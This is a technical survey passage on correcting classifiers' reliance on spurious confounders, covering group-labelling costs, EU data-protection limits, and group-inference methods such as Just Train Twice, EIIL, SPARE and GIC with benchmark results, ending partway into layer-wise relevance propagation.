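An annotator who labels randomly chosen images has to label $m/p$ of them, on average, to find $m$ images from a group with share $p$. If a minority group has a 1% share, finding 100 of its images takes 10,000 annotations, give or take 1,000.

Real minority groups are about this rare. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) report in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that the smallest group makes up 1.2% of Waterbirds, 0.9% of CelebA (blond men) and 0.7% of MultiNLI. Their balanced CelebA set for DFR had 92 images per group. They needed gender labels for half the validation set, about 9,900 images, to find that many blond men.

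Class labels can reduce the number of images an annotator has to check. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training images but 5.7% of the blond ones, so an annotator who looks only at blond people finds 100 men in about 1,750 images. Class labels don't help in Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, where each class has its own minority group that makes up 2% of that class's images. Finding 100 images from each minority group takes 10,000 annotations, whether the annotator searches one class at a time or labels images at random.

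The cost of a single label also varies with the task. *FairDropout* (2025) calls manual group labelling prohibitively costly because it requires expertise in the task. That is truer of tissue slides than of bird photographs, where almost anyone can tell water from land.

Each added binary confounder doubles the number of groups, so two classes and $k$ confounders give $2\cdot 2^k$ groups, which is 4 for one confounder and 64 for five. With five confounders, the annotator gives only five labels per image instead of one, but 800 training images spread evenly over 64 groups would leave 12 or 13 in each. In practice, the groups are far from equal in size. If each of two confounders differs from its usual value for the class in 2% of images, independently of the other, both differ in 0.04%, and finding 100 such images takes about 250,000 random draws.

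Researchers often merge groups to reduce their number. CivilComments, a set of online comments classed as toxic or non-toxic, has labels for whether each comment mentions each of eight identities. Combined with the two classes, these labels would make 512 groups. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, replace the eight labels with one that records whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, keep the confounders separate and train one small network to recognise each, so the number of networks grows with the number of confounders, $k$, and not with $2^k$. They still need a label for every confounder on every training image. They also warn that suppressing one confounder can make a model rely more on another, so labelling only the most obvious one is risky.

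### Labelling only a part

DFR needs group labels only on a held-out set, and LaBonte and colleagues tested how many minority images this set must contain. They kept its total size fixed and replaced part of the worst group with other images of the same class. Averaged over four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group images (23 images of blond men on CelebA) gave 67% of the improvement over ordinary training that the full group gave.

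Some of the improvement comes from balancing the classes, which requires no group labels. On CelebA, retraining the last layer on held-out images gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.9% without balancing, 73.7% with balanced classes and 87.0% with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes did as well as balancing the groups, but only because whoever built the held-out set knew the backgrounds and included as many land as water backgrounds within each class.

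Nam and colleagues use a small labelled set to label everything else. Their method, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the confounder from the labelled images.
2. Let it predict the confounder on unlabelled images, and train it further on its own confident predictions.
3. Set the confidence threshold separately for each group, so that every group contributes about the same number of images.
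4. Give every training image a predicted label, from a network that did not train on that image, and run Group DRO with these labels.

Without step 3, the large groups dominate the images used for training. In a CelebA experiment with 993 labelled images, switching from a single threshold to separate ones raised the share of blond men in those images from 0.68% to 29.5%, and the network's accuracy at recognising blond men as men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

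That is still a poor labeller, because it also labelled 7.3% of the blond women as men, and there are more than 16 times as many blond women as blond men. If these rates hold across the training set, the group labelled "blond men" contains about 1,050 men and 1,670 women. Group DRO nevertheless reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, against 88.5% with the true labels. The group is 39% men, a much higher share than among blond people in CelebA generally, and this seems to be enough for group DRO to work well.

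SSA needed very few minority examples here. The 993 labelled images included eight blond men, and only four of them were used to train the predictor. But the predictor also learned from over 100,000 unlabelled images and started from ImageNet weights. A team with 800 images in total would not have such a large unlabelled set, and would have little reason to leave any images unlabelled.

LaBonte and colleagues' method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), chooses which images to label by comparing a fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in its training. It ranks held-out images by how much the two networks' predictions differ, obtains class labels for the top few, and adjusts the last layer on those. It uses as few as 20 class labels, and less than 3% of those in the held-out set. SELF uses group labels only to choose settings, not in training.

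The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. SSA used 5% of the validation set's group labels, while Group DRO used all the group labels in the training and validation data.

| Dataset | Group labels for SSA | SSA | Group DRO | SELF | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 93.0 | 92.4 |
| CelebA | 993 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| CivilComments | 2,259 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 81.8 |
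| MultiNLI | 4,123 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 70.7 | 70.8 |

SSA should be compared with Group DRO, and SELF with DFR, because the two studies use different setups and even define the groups in CivilComments differently. Each method scores at most about three points below the one it is compared with. It is less clear how much of SELF's success comes from disagreement. When LaBonte and colleagues picked the examples at random instead, the results were 91.1%, 80.2%, 80.5% and 65.0%, so disagreement helped most on MultiNLI and did not help on CivilComments.

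More recent work has further reduced the number of group-labelled images needed. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images, compared with 90.9% with the full reference set. A variant without any group labels reached 89.3%, but it relies on held-out data that resemble the test data, which on Waterbirds again means balanced backgrounds.

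Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how well a model can pick out rare cases for labelling. Random batches contained 3.6% minority samples, while batches chosen by three common selection rules contained 30% to 54%. At those rates, finding 100 minority samples takes roughly 180 to 330 labels instead of 2,800. This study again used class labels, but a team could use the same rules to decide which images to check for the confounder.

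Finding the rare cases was not enough, however. Chew and Wang began with 4,500 labelled samples and added 500 more. On Waterbirds, one of the selection rules gave a minority-group accuracy of 39.1%, below the 43.8% from random selection. They argue that a few hundred new images have too little influence among thousands of old ones, or that the network memorises them. They then kept the new images separate and trained the network so that a step on the older data also reduced the loss on the new batch. This raised minority-group accuracy to 69.0% with the same selection rule.

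### Hospitals, scanners and dates

Many datasets record where, when and with what equipment each sample was collected. These records can serve directly as confounder labels, without extra labelling work. In Camelyon17, for example, the hospital is a proxy for the colour cast of its slides.

A record of each image's source can also help decide which images to label next. A model that relies on the background can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so choosing individual images by the model's uncertainty would miss that one. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) therefore average the model's uncertainty over all unlabelled images from each source, such as a hospital, and next label images from the source with the highest average.

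On Camelyon17, this reached 90% accuracy at the worst of the five hospitals with about 66 class labels. Sampling equally from all hospitals took 464 labels, and sampling at random never reached 80%. Ordinary uncertainty sampling took about 370, so the weakness is real but the approach is still useful. Accuracy at the worst hospital is an easier standard than worst-group accuracy, because a hospital's average can be high even when the model gets a small group wrong.

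Records of where data came from can be a poor substitute for the confounder when the sources do not differ in the relevant way. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues give the example of bird photographs from Portugal and Spain, where the species may be much the same, while photographs from Iceland would add something new. Records also work less well when a single source mixes both kinds of data. In Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues' tests on coloured digits with 12 sources, the method's advantage shrank but did not disappear as the share of data of the other kind in each source rose from 1% to 10%.

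The most serious problem is that a record usually stands for many things at once. Suppose 90% of the images from one hospital have a colour cast and 10% of those from another do. Within one class, the difference between the two hospitals' average activations is then

$$\bar a_{1}-\bar a_{2}=(0.9-0.1)\,v+u,$$

where $v$ is the effect of the colour cast and $u$ is the effect of everything else that differs between the hospitals. The mixing only shortens $v$, which is harmless for a method that needs its direction. But if one hospital treats more advanced cancers, $u$ contains part of the causal feature, and P-ClArC or RR-ClArC would suppress that as well. A date has the same weakness, and it helps only if something relevant changed at a known time, such as the scanner or the staining procedure.

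### Personal characteristics and EU law

When the confounder is a personal characteristic, the law may restrict who can record it. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. The list of categories, quoted by the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026), covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on it, so Article 9 doesn't prevent a team from labelling photographs by gender, although the GDPR's general rules still apply. Article 9 does apply to a label for a patient's chest tube, because that is data about health.

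The EU's AI Act now has its own exception for work on bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act, and the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, by the privacy association IAPP. The first paragraph of the new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if they meet every condition on a list. The first condition, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, is that they could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data. A provider that could correct its model with scanner records would therefore find it hard to justify recording patients' ethnic origin.

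Partial labelling may not help much here. Article 9 covers data that reveal a characteristic, so it probably also covers a predicted label for ethnic origin, and a method like SSA would produce one for everybody in the training set. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that separate proposals to amend the GDPR itself still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026.

### What annotators get wrong or cannot label

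Even a low error rate can leave a small group with many mislabelled images. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, each class has 392 majority and 8 minority training images. An annotator who mislabels 2% of each would put about eight majority images into the minority group, so half of that group would be wrong. At a 10% error rate, only about 15% of it would be right. Rechecking the images marked as minority takes little work, since there are only about 16 per class at a 2% error rate, but it does not recover minority images that the annotator missed.

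The standard benchmarks contain such errors. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds has incorrect labels, which they kept so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones. CelebA's attribute labels are inconsistent too, which is unsurprising when annotators have to judge from one photograph who is blond. Wrong class labels also hurt accuracy. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, corrupting 30% of the reference set's class labels reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.9% to 82.5%.

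Dividing a continuous confounder such as follicle size into groups requires an arbitrary threshold, even with a perfect annotator. Group DRO and DFR need that threshold because they work with separate groups. The covariance formula for the CAV could use the measured value directly, since it gives the slope of a regression of the activations on $q$. Delzer and Bender used the two-way split for the CAV as well, which simplified the comparison but discarded the measured values.

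Annotators can only label attributes that somebody has thought of. Delzer and Bender cite an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. A team that suspected the classifier relied on the background could have labelled every meadow and stable in the dataset without noticing the tag. Records are a partial exception, because a hospital's name is on file whether or not anyone suspects that it matters.

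## Inferring groups from a first model's mistakes

A biased model's errors give information about the confounder, even when nobody knows what the confounder is. In the symmetric version of Squares, for example, treating the uncorrected model's five validation errors as the minority would have found all four minority images and wrongly included one other image.

Many methods for inferring groups automatically start by training a model that relies on the confounder. They treat the samples it gets wrong as the minority group, then train a second model that gives those samples more weight.

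The errors are rarely as clean as in Squares. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training samples belong to minority groups, and the first model misclassifies 16 of these and 29 others. The inferred group then has 45 samples. Recall is the share of the true minority that it contains, precision is the share of it that is truly minority, and the Jaccard overlap divides the samples that both groups share by the samples in either:

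$$\text{recall}=\frac{16}{20}=80\%\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{16}{45}\approx 36\%\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{16}{20+29}\approx 33\%$$

Most of the inferred group is wrong, but minority samples are still 18 times as common in it as in the whole dataset. If the second model counts each of the 45 samples $u$ times, the minority's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{16u+4}{45u+955},$$

which is 2% at $u=1$ and 17% at $u=20$. It can never exceed 36%, however large $u$ is, so the precision limits how far upweighting can balance the data.

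The Squares model eventually classified all 800 training images correctly, so a list of its training errors at that point would have been empty. Training of the first model therefore has to stop early, or something else has to keep the model from memorising the minority.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the recipe in its plainest form:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data).
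2. Collect the training samples it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a second model with the samples in $E$ repeated $u$ times, which amounts to minimising

$$u\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f(w,x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f(w,x_i),y_i\big).$$

On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. The table shows how well the error sets captured the group on which ordinary training did worst.

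| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data (%) | Its share of the error set, or precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2 | 19.1 | 87.5 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 9.4 | 94.7 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 2.2 | 67.1 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 7.8 | 96.9 |

An error set can also contain many samples from the rarer class that follow the usual link. On Waterbirds, more than half of the set consists of waterbirds on water. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the images, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies many of them for that reason. Landbirds on water make up roughly 27% of the set, in addition to the worst group, waterbirds on land. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set are blond women, who also belong to the rarer class.

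These extra samples contribute to the result, since removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Ordinary training reached 72.6%, so more than half of the gain came from the rest of the set. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The set seems to work because of its mix of groups, not because it picks out unusually difficult images.

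Keeping the error set fixed also matters. Updating it from the second model's own errors every 50 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, but updating it every 10 epochs gave 77.1%. An older approach, which at every step focuses on the samples with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9%. As the selected samples changed, the share of them that were waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10%.

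### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had earlier trained the two models side by side, with a continuous weight for each sample instead of a list of errors. They first examined when a confounder does harm. In one of their datasets, 99% of the images of each handwritten digit had the same colour. A network trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour instead reached 99.97%, so the digit did no harm as a confounder.

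This fits simplicity bias, since colour is easier to learn than a digit's shape. In the harmful case, the loss on samples that follow the usual link dropped quickly to almost zero. The loss on the other samples rose at first and began to fall only once the network had fitted the majority.

Chest X-rays show the same asymmetry. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), a network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to use the image's source, but when the task was to identify the source, the network showed almost no sign of using the pneumonia.

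Learning from Failure makes the first model even more biased by changing its loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, the new loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{GCE}}=p^{\,q}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{CE}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $q=0.7$, a sample that the model already classifies with 90% probability keeps 93% of its usual influence on training, while one at 10% keeps only 20%. The model therefore goes on refining what it learned first and largely neglects the samples that contradict it.

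The second model weights each sample by comparing the two models' cross-entropy losses, $\ell_B$ for the biased model and $\ell_D$ for the one being corrected:

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

If $\ell_D$ is 0.5, a sample gets a weight of 0.8 when the biased model's loss on it is 2, and 0.09 when that loss is 0.05.

The method needed the altered loss to work. On the coloured digits, the full method raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, but with an ordinarily trained first model it reached only 49.9%, no better than with no correction. The ordinary model classified about half of the minority samples correctly, so it had learned part of the causal feature, and its losses no longer separated the groups well. This is a problem for group inference in general, which stops working when the first model learns too much of the causal feature.

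### Environment inference

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, approach the problem through environments. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital's images, within which the confounder's link to the class has one strength. If a model's internal representation $\Phi(x)$ captures only the causal feature, then the same representation should imply the same class probabilities in any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$:

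$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\;e_1]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\;e_2]$$

Methods for invariant learning use known environments to find such a representation. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) is for data without known environments. It looks for the split of the data in which an existing model violates the condition as badly as possible:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
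2. Give each sample $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to maximise the size of the gradient

$$\nabla_s\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(s\,\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{at } s=1.$$

3. Train a second model on the inferred environments, with Group DRO or a method for invariant learning.

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ is the first model's output, and $s$ scales all its outputs up or down. A gradient of zero means that the model's confidence is about right for that environment. A large gradient means that the model should be much more or much less confident on the samples in that environment.

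A model that classifies Waterbirds purely by background is right for about 95% of the training photographs. Suppose one environment contains every photograph in which bird and background match, and another contains the remaining 5%. To be accurate, the model should be certain of its answers in the first environment and reverse them in the second. Creager and colleagues prove that, for a model using only the confounder, this split violates the condition as much as possible. On the real Waterbirds data, most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land ended up in the same inferred environment.

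EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels. On CivilComments, it raised accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for true labels. The CivilComments experiment used a faster version of EIIL that groups samples by the model's confidence. The two resulting environments were the first model's errors and its correct answers, so EIIL's elaborate objective produced the same split that Just Train Twice uses.

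The proof requires a first model that uses only the confounder, and EIIL can fail badly if the model relies on the causal feature instead. On Waterbirds, stopping the first model's training early worked better, probably because its answers depend mostly on the background at that stage.

### Clustering early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use the first model's outputs as a whole and not just its errors. Their method, SPARE (separate early and resample), has three steps:

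1. Train a network for a few epochs, often only one or two.
2. Within each class, cluster the samples by the network's outputs, and choose the number of clusters by how well separated they are.
3. Train the network with a sampling scheme that draws from small clusters more often than their size would imply.

SPARE clusters each class separately, so samples from a rare class cannot be mistaken for a minority group, as they were in the error sets above.

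The method rests on an analysis of a wide two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Let $v_c$ be the causal feature of class $c$ and $v_s$ a confounder value, with $n_c$ samples in the class, $n_{c,s}$ of them with that confounder value, and $n_{c',s}$ samples with the same value in the other class. Early on, the two features' contributions to the output grow in proportion to

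$$n_c\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\quad\text{(causal feature)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (n_{c,s}-n_{c',s})\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\quad\text{(confounder)}.$$

In Delzer and Bender's symmetric training sets, $n_c$ is 400 and the difference in the second expression is $392-8=384$, so the confounder leads if it is 2% stronger than the causal feature. In the asymmetric sets, the difference is only $392-200=192$, so the confounder must be 44% stronger to lead, and the groups should be harder to separate. This is a rough guide at best, since the theorem assumes orthogonal features and more training samples than input dimensions, and 800 images are far too few to meet the second assumption.

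A second result concerns a slightly later stage, when the nearly linear phase ends. If the confounder varies much less relative to its strength than the causal feature does, it then almost entirely determines the output for most majority samples.

### Benchmark results from 2020 to 2025

Yang and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets, taking some of the figures from earlier benchmarks. The coloured digits here have five classes, with a 99.5% match between class and colour. UrbanCars has two confounders, the background and an object beside the car. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

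| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| EIIL | 72.8 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO (true labels) | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 75.2 |

Every method did much better than ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA, which explains why this line of work attracted so much interest. All the inference methods in the table used some group-labelled validation data for tuning.

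Better grouping alone can't explain why SPARE scored higher than Group DRO, which used the true group labels. A further experiment, apparently on Waterbirds, combined SPARE's groups with the upsampling from Just Train Twice. This gave 86.2%, about three points more than Just Train Twice with its own groups. The other five points of SPARE's lead over Just Train Twice came from how SPARE samples the groups.

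Results on UrbanCars show a different weakness. When the first model was trained for one epoch, Just Train Twice left an accuracy gap of 8.1 points for unusual backgrounds and 13.3 for unusual objects. With two epochs, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3 points, so reducing the reliance on one confounder, objects, had increased the reliance on the other, backgrounds. SPARE's gaps were 5.3 and 3.1 points.

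Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification*, changed how the first model gets its bias. They train it on a random tenth of the data and use it to classify all the data. They keep the half of each class that the model classifies most confidently, which should contain few minority samples, and train a new model on those samples. They repeat the selection up to three times. The last model's predicted class serves as the confounder label, so a photograph labelled "landbird" that the model classifies as a waterbird counts as a landbird on water.

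This gives a label for every group instead of a single list of suspect examples. When Group DRO used these labels instead of the true ones, its worst-group accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.5% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 85.2% on CelebA. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the tuned upweighting factor with weights computed from the group sizes, and selected models by worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require group labels. Their full method reached 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA.

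Using the predicted class as the confounder label assumes that each class has its own dominant confounder value. The researchers acknowledge that the method may do worse where this assumption fails, as it does in Delzer and Bender's asymmetric datasets, where dark squares, for instance, appear equally often on dark and bright backgrounds. Small datasets are also a problem, because a tenth of 800 images is only 80, which is very few for training a network from random weights. Zhao and colleagues used pretrained networks for their photographs.

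### Is the confounder learned first?

Inferring groups from a first model's mistakes works best if, at some point in training, the model has learned the confounder but not yet the causal feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested whether such a point exists, using artificial data in which they could set the complexity of both features.

Each input is a string of values that are either $+1$ or $-1$. One block of positions determines the causal feature, a separate block determines the confounder, and the remaining positions are noise. The class always equals the causal feature, and the confounder agrees with it in a share $\lambda$ of the samples. Both features are of the same type, either parity or staircase, and the number of positions $d$ in a block sets how complex its feature is:

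$$\text{parity: }\;x_1x_2\cdots x_d\qquad\quad \text{staircase: }\;\operatorname{sign}\big(x_1+x_1x_2+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\big)$$

For the block $(-1,+1,-1)$, the parity is $+1$. The three staircase terms are $-1$, $-1$ and $+1$, so the staircase value is $-1$.

A network that uses all but one of the positions in a parity can only guess, because changing the value at the remaining position flips the answer. In a staircase with three positions, by contrast, $x_1$ alone matches the answer 75% of the time, so a network that has learned only part of the feature does better than guessing. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with $d$, while the time needed to learn a staircase grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases are closer to real data, in which networks also build complex features from simpler ones.

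They trained small two-layer networks with $\lambda=0.9$. The confounder was a parity of 4 positions and the causal feature a parity of 10. The networks learned the confounder almost completely before the causal feature emerged. They explain this order by analysing the first training step, where, for large $\lambda$, the gradient favours the confounder by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in the number of positions. Just Train Twice and SPARE both identified the minority well on this kind of data.

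With staircases of 7 and 14 positions, the network learned both features at the same time, starting with the simple terms of each. Its errors never depended on the confounder alone.

The researchers then ran both methods on two harder datasets. The first had 60,000 samples, with staircases of 10 positions for the confounder and 14 for the causal feature. Each image in the second combined a picture of a cat or a dog, which determined the class, with a picture of a truck or a car, which matched the class in 95% of cases. The researchers inferred the groups after every epoch and compared them with the true minority. Even at the best epoch, the Jaccard overlap was below 0.5 on both datasets. After upsampling with the best inferred groups, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the images, and they report no improvement.

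An inferred group can still be useful when its Jaccard overlap with the minority is below 50%. The overlap was 33% in the example at the start of this section. It was about 31% for the two minority groups of Waterbirds together, calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures, and Just Train Twice gained 14 points there. The same overlap is less useful when the minority is larger. With 6,000 minority samples among 60,000, a recall of 80% and an overlap of 33% would make minority samples 3.6 times as common in the inferred group as in the data, rather than 18 times. The harder datasets, like Delzer and Bender's four resampled ones, also have balanced classes, so the methods could not gain anything by upweighting a rare class.

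The failure to raise worst-group accuracy is therefore the stronger evidence, and it occurred even though the networks had learned the causal feature. When Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on data with balanced groups, average group accuracy was about 81% on the staircases and 78% on the images. Correct group labels would have helped, but the first model could not provide them.

The researchers designed these artificial tests to be difficult, but they also found poor overlap on the real benchmark datasets they examined. They question whether inferred groups explain the gains on those datasets, since balancing the classes often does about as well. The evidence on class balancing conflicts. LaBonte and colleagues greatly improved CelebA results by retraining the last layer with balanced classes, whereas Yang and colleagues gained nothing on Waterbirds or CelebA by balancing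 the classes in ordinary training.

On another set of joined images, networks pretrained on ImageNet relied little on the confounder at any stage, even when it was simple and strongly linked to the class. This makes the classifier better but its mistakes less useful for inferring the groups.

### How a learned confounder slows the causal feature

Qiu and colleagues also found that a simpler confounder causes a longer delay in learning the causal feature, and that even one almost as complex as the causal feature causes some delay. The strength of the link made little difference until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, after which training times rose steeply.

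A short derivation explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned the confounder as well as possible, while the rest, whose output is still close to zero, has not yet learned the causal feature. The confounder indicates the correct class in a fraction $\lambda$ of the samples, so the network can do no better than assign probability $\lambda$ to the indicated class. With cross-entropy loss, each sample's influence on the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

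- Samples in which the two features agree make up a share $\lambda$ of the data. The correct class has probability $\lambda$, so each has an influence of $1-\lambda$.
- Samples in which they disagree make up a share $1-\lambda$. The correct class has probability $1-\lambda$, so each has an influence of $\lambda$.

Both kinds contribute $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ in total. Because these amounts are equal, the confounder's effect cancels out, and the gradient points in the same direction as it would on balanced data. Only its size changes. The sum is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ when the features are unrelated ($\lambda=\tfrac12$), so the gradient for the causal feature shrinks by the factor

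$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2}=4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

At $\lambda=0.9$ this is 0.36. At $\lambda=0.98$, the value in Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, it is 0.08, so the model would at first learn the causal feature at about a thirteenth of the normal speed.

Group inference relies on this delay, which lasts longer when the link is stronger. But the derivation assumes that the network has learned the confounder first, so it doesn't apply to the staircases, where both features grow together. It also assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, and there is some evidence for this in trained networks. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons in the last layer mattered for recognising the bird and 72 for recognising the background, but only 6 mattered for both.

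The network does not always drop the confounder after learning the causal feature. At high values of $\lambda$, it kept the confounder in its representation throughout training, while at values around 0.6 it gradually lost the confounder.

### More precise inference

Some researchers see the remaining gap between inferred and true labels as a reason to improve the inference. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, argue that earlier work concentrated on the second model and neglected the accuracy of the groups. Their method, Group Inference via data Comparison (GIC), uses a second dataset with a different mix of groups. It trains a classifier to produce a confounder label $\hat q$ by minimising

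$$H(y,\hat q)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat q)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat q)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is small when $\hat q$ predicts the class well in the training data. The KL divergence measures how much the link between $\hat q$ and the class differs between the training data and the comparison data, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. The divergence is zero for a causal feature, whose link to the class is the same in both datasets, so the KL term steers the classifier towards confounders, whose link changes.

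The size of this signal depends on the comparison data. If water backgrounds go with waterbirds in 98% of training images and 50% of comparison images, the divergence for those images is about 0.6. If the comparison figure is 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.05. If the two datasets have the same mix, the divergence is zero and GIC reduces to an ordinary first model.

Han and Zou tested the same correction methods with groups inferred in three ways. With upsampling on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 81.5% using an ordinary first model, 84.8% using EIIL's environments and 87.2% using GIC. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures barely differed, at 83.8%, 81.3% and 84.1%. More precise groups can help, but how much they help varies greatly between datasets.

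On CelebA, 91.7% of the people GIC assigned to the wrong gender were women with short hair, and the rest were men with long hair. GIC seems to have found a visual feature similar to gender, and this feature may be closer than the annotators' label to what the classifier relies on.

Yang and colleagues ran a more realistic test of SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in nine broad classes with no confounder known beforehand. SPARE's clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified frogs on leaves. SPARE found 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice and 78.8% for EIIL. It raised accuracy on the minority frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%. Just Train Twice matched this for frogs but lowered accuracy on the minority insect images from 91.7% to 75.0%, while SPARE raised it slightly to 92.9%.

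The frog result may rest on as few as 26 test images, since all the reported accuracies for that group are multiples of 1/26. If so, the improvement amounts to three more images classified correctly. The discovery was also partly manual. The researchers looked through the clusters from several epochs to find the leaves, then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the results and tune the competing methods.

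Neither study solves the problem that Qiu and colleagues raised. The green leaves are a visually obvious confounder that the network learned early, within eight epochs. SPARE was already known to work on confounders of this kind, but it was one of the two methods that failed on the staircases. GIC is more promising for the staircases because it uses a difference between datasets rather than the order of learning, but Han and Zou did not test it on features that a network learns together.

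GIC also needs comparison data. Delzer and Bender's resampled validation sets have the same mix of groups as their training sets, so they would provide no signal. Han and Zou suggest that a team without other data can resample the training set according to a first model's errors, but this makes GIC depend on those errors again. Even perfect inference would find only 16 minority images in a symmetric training set, so the risk of memorisation would remain.

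## Clustering explanations of a model's decisions

Groups can't be inferred from the symmetric Squares model's mistakes on its training images, because it made none. But it presumably classified most of the images by their background and memorized the 16 minority images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is meant to find such differences. It computes what contributed to the model's decision on each image, then clusters images with similar explanations. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to infer the group labels that Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need. It recovered the groups almost perfectly on Squares but gave no usable labels on CelebA Blond.

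### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

An attribution map gives each pixel a score for its contribution to one decision. SpRAy usually gets these scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output $f(x)$ for a class and distributes it backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. Suppose neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. It then contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and it receives the corresponding share of neuron $j$'s relevance $R_j$:

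$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j,\qquad \sum_i R_i=\sum_j R_j=f(x)$$

The second equation says that the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the model's output.

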